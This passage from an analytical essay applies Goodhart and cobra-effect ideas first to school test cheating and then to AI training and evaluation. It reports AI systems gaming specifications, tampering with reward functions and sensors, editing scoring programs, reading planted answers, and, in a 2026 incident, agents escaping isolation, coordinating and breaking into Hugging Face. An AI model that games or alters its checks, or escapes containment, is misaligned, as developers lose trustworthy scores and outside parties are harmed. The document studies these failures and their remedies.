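Audits and secure records help prevent falsification. Staff in Chicago's schools had many opportunities to cheat. The exams arrived a week or two early, third-grade teachers could supervise their own pupils, and after the test staff "cleaned" the answer sheets by erasing stray marks and darkening faint ones. A school system can deliver exams later, send in outside supervisors and collect the sheets immediately. Jacob and Levitt found less cheating in mixed-grade classrooms, where a teacher had to handle two different exams at once, so making cheating harder probably reduces it.

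Audits can also catch falsification afterwards. Jacob and Levitt describe Stratfield, an award-winning elementary school in Connecticut. In 1996, the company that scored its test found up to five times as many erasures there as at other schools in the district. Of these erasures, 89% changed a wrong answer to a right one, and the pupils' scores fell significantly on a retest. But such an audit would find nothing wrong at a school that had left out its weakest pupil, because the four scores it reported would all be genuine.

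A complete count of pupils would expose that school, which has five pupils but reported four scores. The regulator can also remove the reward for leaving pupils out by counting a missing score as 0. The school's average then falls to 52, which is worse than the 60 it would have got by testing everyone. But a school with a sick pupil gets the same penalty. Using the pupil's previous score, where there is one, would be fairer.

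A complete count also requires categories that schools cannot manipulate. Figlio and Getzler expected schools to still have an incentive to reclassify pupils even after a new federal law required special education pupils to take part in testing. In Chicago, cheating was less common in classes with more pupils whose scores did not count, presumably because there was less to gain. A regulator who starts counting every pupil may therefore push some schools from excluding pupils to cheating, and would need audits as well.

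Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, suggests three ways to make a metric harder to target, each with its own problems:

- Secret metrics: people cannot aim at a metric they don't know. But they may guess it from who gets rewarded, and managers whose own results depend on it have a reason to leak it. Secrecy works better for a metric that the regulator uses once and then changes, like a new exam each year.
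- Metrics specified later: the regulator chooses the weights, or discards measures that people have gamed, after seeing the results. This delays feedback and can look unfair, and it gives whoever chooses the weights an opportunity for corruption. Manheim advises leaving only part of the metric open and giving the decision to someone without a direct stake.
- Randomised metrics: chance decides which measures count or how much, so gaming any one of them pays less on average. Random weights also match the goal less well than carefully chosen ones, and people may resent being rewarded by lottery.

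He also warns that adding more metrics does not help if people can cheat on all of them in the same way. Testing more subjects, for instance, will not stop pupils from cheating.

These measures work best against people who prepare for a particular metric. Secret questions stop a teacher from teaching the answers in advance, but not from changing the answer sheets afterwards. They also do little to stop the exclusion of pupils who would probably get low scores whatever the questions were.

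Choosing the tested pupils at random makes more sense as a defence against exclusion. An inspector could arrive on the day of the test, draw three of the five names from the school roll and insist on testing those three. The expected average would be 60, but the actual average could be anywhere from 50 to 70, so the method suits large schools better than small ones. It also requires a roll that the school cannot edit before the inspector arrives.

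## Selection and tampering in AI systems

An AI developer is a regulator, like the education ministry. In reinforcement learning, the developer sets tasks, scores each attempt and adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. The reward is the metric M, and the goal G is what the developer wants from the system.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes three common sources of reward: a reward model trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer, an AI model acting as judge, and a verifier, a program that checks something definite, such as whether code passes its tests.

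The cobra model fits AI training only loosely, because the breeders in the story knew about the bounty and acted on it, while a trained system may not represent its reward at all. A kennel that breeds from its fastest dogs gets faster dogs, even though the dogs don't know they are being timed. Similarly, a system may end up pursuing something that merely accompanied reward during training, such as agreeing with people, in which case the equation "new goal = old goal + metric" is wrong.

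Training also selects among a system's attempts. If a few attempts happen to alter a test and score well, training reinforces them, and the finished system alters tests. One could call this selection by the training process or intervention by the system. Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions concern what the rewarded agent does, so a system that alters a test for reward produces a normal cobra effect, regardless of how it learned to.

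### Specification gaming and reward tampering

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies an AI system's stated objective but not the designer's intention. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind described it in a 2020 post. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) mentions a well-known case in which a system playing a boat-racing game learned to hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. The boat did hit the targets, and the game counted the hits correctly. The system changed the events in the game that cause the score, without changing how the game calculated it.

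In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) define reward tampering narrowly, as inappropriate influence on the reward process itself, and explicitly exclude gaming of a reward function. They distinguish two kinds. A system can change the reward function, meaning the program that computes the reward or the feedback that trains that program. It can also corrupt the function's inputs, the information it receives about the world.

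In their running example, a system pushes objects around a grid, and its reward is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. Suppose the goal area starts empty, with one diamond and three rocks elsewhere on the grid.

| What the system does | True diamonds minus rocks | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pushes the diamond in | 1 | 1 |
| Makes the function count rocks as diamonds, then pushes everything in | −2 | 4 |
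| Makes the sensor report four diamonds and moves nothing | 0 | 4 |

The false sensor reading, like a forged grade, leaves the goal unchanged. Changing the function also leaves the goal unchanged at first, but the system then optimizes the changed function, and the goal ends up worse off than if the system had done nothing.

Both kinds of tampering are metric manipulation if the metric includes both the sensor and the function. In a more detailed causal diagram, the sensor reading is an intermediate variable between the world and the reward, and Manheim and Garrabrant would put tampering with it under a different type of causal Goodhart. Under either classification, a system that tampers to get the reward produces a normal cobra effect. The boat also produces one, although it doesn't tamper with anything.

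The two kinds of tampering need different remedies. Everitt and colleagues consider removing the motive to change the reward function with agents that judge every plan by their current function. The plan in the second row is worth −2 by that function, so the agent has no reason to carry it out. The agent still has a motive to tamper with the sensor, because the current function would return 4 for a false report of four diamonds. To address this, they consider basing the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of on raw readings.

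These results assume an agent that optimises its reward, so they don't cover a system that has learned to pursue something else. The causal diagrams that Everitt and colleagues use can rule out a motive to tamper, but they can't show that one exists.

"Reward hacking", the most common term in recent work, has a broad meaning in ordinary use, but some theoretical definitions are narrower. Wang and colleagues cite a formal definition under which reward hacking occurs only if optimising the metric makes true performance strictly worse. This excludes cases where a system forges its score but leaves the goal untouched.

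### The best of n answers

In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers to the same prompt and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. The language model isn't retrained, so the method involves only selection. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured how far this selection can be taken. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its labels. Then they picked answers by a small model's score and scored those answers with the large model.

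The true score rose with n at first and later fell. It followed the formula

true score = d × (α − βd), where d² = log n − (n − 1)/n

Here α and β are constants that depend on the reward model, and an unselected answer scores 0 on average. Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, where it still held.

The true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to 0 at twice that value. Since d grows slowly with n, doubling it can take many more samples. If the score peaked at the best of 10, for example, it would return to 0 at about the best of 740.

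"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the shortfall in α to regressional Goodhart and most of β to extremal Goodhart, because a very wide search finds answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. Larger reward models had a smaller β. The paper also calculates, under some simplifying assumptions, that repeatedly retraining the reward model on fresh judgments during reinforcement learning would recover part of the extremal loss and none of the regressional loss.

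The experiment shows the mechanism of the non-causal cobra effect without the incentive, since the program picks answers on the developer's behalf. Gao, Schulman and Hilton did not expect adversarial Goodhart because their GPT-3-series models were too weak to manipulate the reward model. They warned that their formulas might no longer hold for systems capable of doing so.

### Private variants on a public leaderboard

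The companies that build AI systems do have an incentive to select. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the operator scores each model from the votes. The operator is the regulator and wants to rank models by quality. Each company is an agent and gains publicity from a high rank.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed two million of these comparisons. They found that a few companies had privately tested many unreleased variants and were free to publish only the best. Meta tested 27 in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and Google tested 10 in the same three months. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

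To measure the benefit of private testing, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The researchers' simulation is less helpful because its reported results conflict. The gain is about 100 points from 10 variants in the summary of the results, but about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text.

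In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objected that the simulated gain depends entirely on a spread the researchers chose arbitrarily. It put the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this gain falls to zero as new votes arrive. It denied favouring any company, since all of them may test variants, and pointed out that the identical copies' scores were within each other's margins of error.

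That last point is correct but doesn't help the operator much. The margins were about 21 points either way. If they are the usual 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points and a gap of 17 is unremarkable. But choosing the top score favors variants that were overrated by chance. With the same standard error, the highest-scoring of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points too high on average. More votes per variant would reduce the error, which may be why the operator's estimate is lower.

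*Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned technical note that makes the operator's case, points out that a company that tests several variants may find one that is truly better. Helping companies do this is one purpose of a benchmark, and only the part of the score that comes from sampling error is misleading.

However, "truly better" here means better at winning these visitors' votes. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of leaderboard data in training from zero to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test built to resemble the leaderboard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. The operator replied that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and an AI judge, so the result is weak evidence about real votes. If such training does raise a model's rank without making it more useful in general, it is a normal cobra effect, because the company has changed the model.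 New votes from the same kind of visitor would not reveal that the model is no more useful in general.

Singh and colleagues wanted the operator to publish every variant's score and to cap the number of variants, for instance at three. Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, as updated in April 2026, instead still allows companies to test several variants and withdraw them, but treats a score from before release as preliminary until enough fresh votes come in. The fresh votes reduce the effect of luck on the score. To guard against substitution, a company that lists a model before its general release must also confirm in writing that it will release the same model.

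### Altered scores and copied answers

By 2026, AI systems were altering the programs that scored them in experiments. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) asked two small open language models to improve other machine-learning programs, such as one that rates credit risk. The models weren't told to cheat, but the scoring program was in the same workspace as the code they were asked to improve, and they could edit both.

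In half of the runs, the model changed the scoring program or tried to, and reported scores were often well above the true ones. The model did not read the test data during training in any run. The edits had no effect when the experimenters took the score from a clean copy of the program stored elsewhere.

In their figure of one half, Atinafu and Cohen counted any change to the scoring program as an attempt, whatever its purpose. They also pooled two agent designs in equal numbers, so the rate of exactly 50% for both language models may mean that one design always edited the program and the other never did.

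Other tests used scripted attacks that both altered the scoring program and read the test data. Stopping these attacks required both protecting the program and hiding the data, because either defence alone left the other target exposed. In the unscripted runs, protecting the scoring program lengthened the median run by 25% to 31%.

Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CheatBench*, tested nine much more capable systems on ten kinds of task. Each task makes it clear that the user expects honest work and leaves a clue to a way of cheating. In one, the system has to work out from visual clues where a photograph was taken, and the image's metadata points to a file with the coordinates. Overall cheating rates ran from 11.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7. (One of the ten scores measures how far a system shifts its estimates towards the user's views, so the overall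 rate is not purely a share of runs.)

In most of the cases the benchmark counts, the system reads an answer it was supposed to work out. The scorer is intact and marks a correct answer as correct, so this is not tampering in Everitt and colleagues' sense. Whether it harms the goal depends on the goal. Someone who only wants to know where the photograph was taken gets the right answer, but someone testing the system's skill learns nothing about that skill.

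The rates also depend on the set-up. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 41.6% of cases with Meta's own agent software and in 96.6% with a general-purpose alternative. Adding "Don't cheat!" or asking the system to do its own work could reduce cheating substantially, but not reliably, and one system cheated more after the latter request. The benchmark records cheating only where its designers planted an opportunity, so a low rate doesn't prove honesty. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) has the same limitation and therefore calls its rates lower bounds.

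Phan and colleagues compared some current systems with two earlier ones, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The earlier systems found fewer of the planted clues and made less use of those they found. This suggests limited ability kept some earlier systems honest, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton had supposed of the systems they studied. But it can't be the whole explanation if systems also passed up opportunities they had noticed.

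### An attack motivated by the scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking skills escaped their isolation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent evaluator, about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding how the scorer worked, not stealing the answers.

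According to OpenAI, most of the agents did this because they had already obtained the correct answer by cheating and believed that the scorer would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the effort gained them nothing. Training may have contributed, because it had reinforced searching for hidden files and evaluation code. The difficulty of the tasks also mattered. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

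The cobra model doesn't cover the main damage here, because the metric didn't rise and the break-in harmed a company outside the test. An agent can do serious harm while looking for a way to raise M, even if it leaves both M and G unchanged.

The case is also evidence against relying on secret metrics as a defence against gaming by AI systems. A person who doesn't know how an employer calculates a bonus may get on with the job, but these agents investigated the scorer and continued because of a false belief about it. The case also weakens the objection that a system may not represent its reward, since these agents reasoned explicitly about how they would be scored.

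OpenAI's response includes more graders that assess how a system did a task as well as whether it succeeded. These graders reward the system for reporting a broken task or stopping safely, so it can score honestly even when the task is impossible. However, the rating of its conduct is now another metric that it could game.

### Flawed checks and altered checks

A verifier can pass a wrong answer without any tampering. Suppose 1% of a system's answers to a hard problem are right, and the verifier passes all of those and 2% of the wrong ones. Of every 10,000 answers, 100 right and 198 wrong ones pass, so about a third of the passing answers are right. If the system can't solve the problem at all, every passing answer is wrong. A developer who keeps whatever passes is selecting on the verifier's errors, just as the funder selected on the researchers' optimism.

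Training that rewards wrong answers for passing a check can turn those errors into a habit. Suppose a test checks a sorting program on three lists. A system might learn to write a program that stores the three sorted lists and returns them. The system could also delete the test. Either way, a program that can't sort gets full marks, but storing the answers exploits a flaw in the test, while deleting the test alters the check itself. *RH-Detect* (2026), which merges several collections of such cases, classifies "verifier exploitation" as an evaluation exploit and the removal of a verifier's check as tampering.

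The choice of remedy depends on whether the problem is selection or tampering. A developer can rescore the same work with a clean copy of the scorer, or use a new check with fresh data. *BAITBENCH* (2026) takes the second approach. It plants a shortcut that works in the public data but not in the held-back data, so a large gap between the two scores exposes gaming.

| How the score rose | Clean copy of the same scorer | New check with fresh data |
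| --- | --- | --- |
| A company kept the luckiest of many models | Stays high | Falls |
| A wrong answer passed a flawed test | Stays high | Falls |
| The system read the answers | Stays high | Falls if the questions are new |
| The system falsified the scorer's inputs | Stays high if the copy reads the same inputs | Falls |
| The system altered the scorer | Falls | Falls |

The new check catches more problems than the clean copy of the scorer, provided it doesn't share the old check's flaw, but it takes more work and becomes less reliable once systems train on it. The clean copy takes little work but catches only an altered scorer. If a score falls on the new check but not on the clean copy, the developer should look for a flaw in the test, false inputs or luck, and locking the scorer won't help.

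Some cases fit neither description. Everitt and colleagues mention a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular moves. A capable system could use it to set its own score. Every move is legal, as when a system exploits a flawed test, but the system ends up controlling the score directly. An unmodified copy of the game would give the same result, because it contains the same bug.

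Everitt and colleagues count this as tampering with the reward function. Their definition depends on what the user assumed, explicitly or not, such as that nobody can rewrite the score from inside the game. The same exploit can therefore be tampering for one developer and a flawed specification for another who never made that assumption, though both would have to fix the bug.
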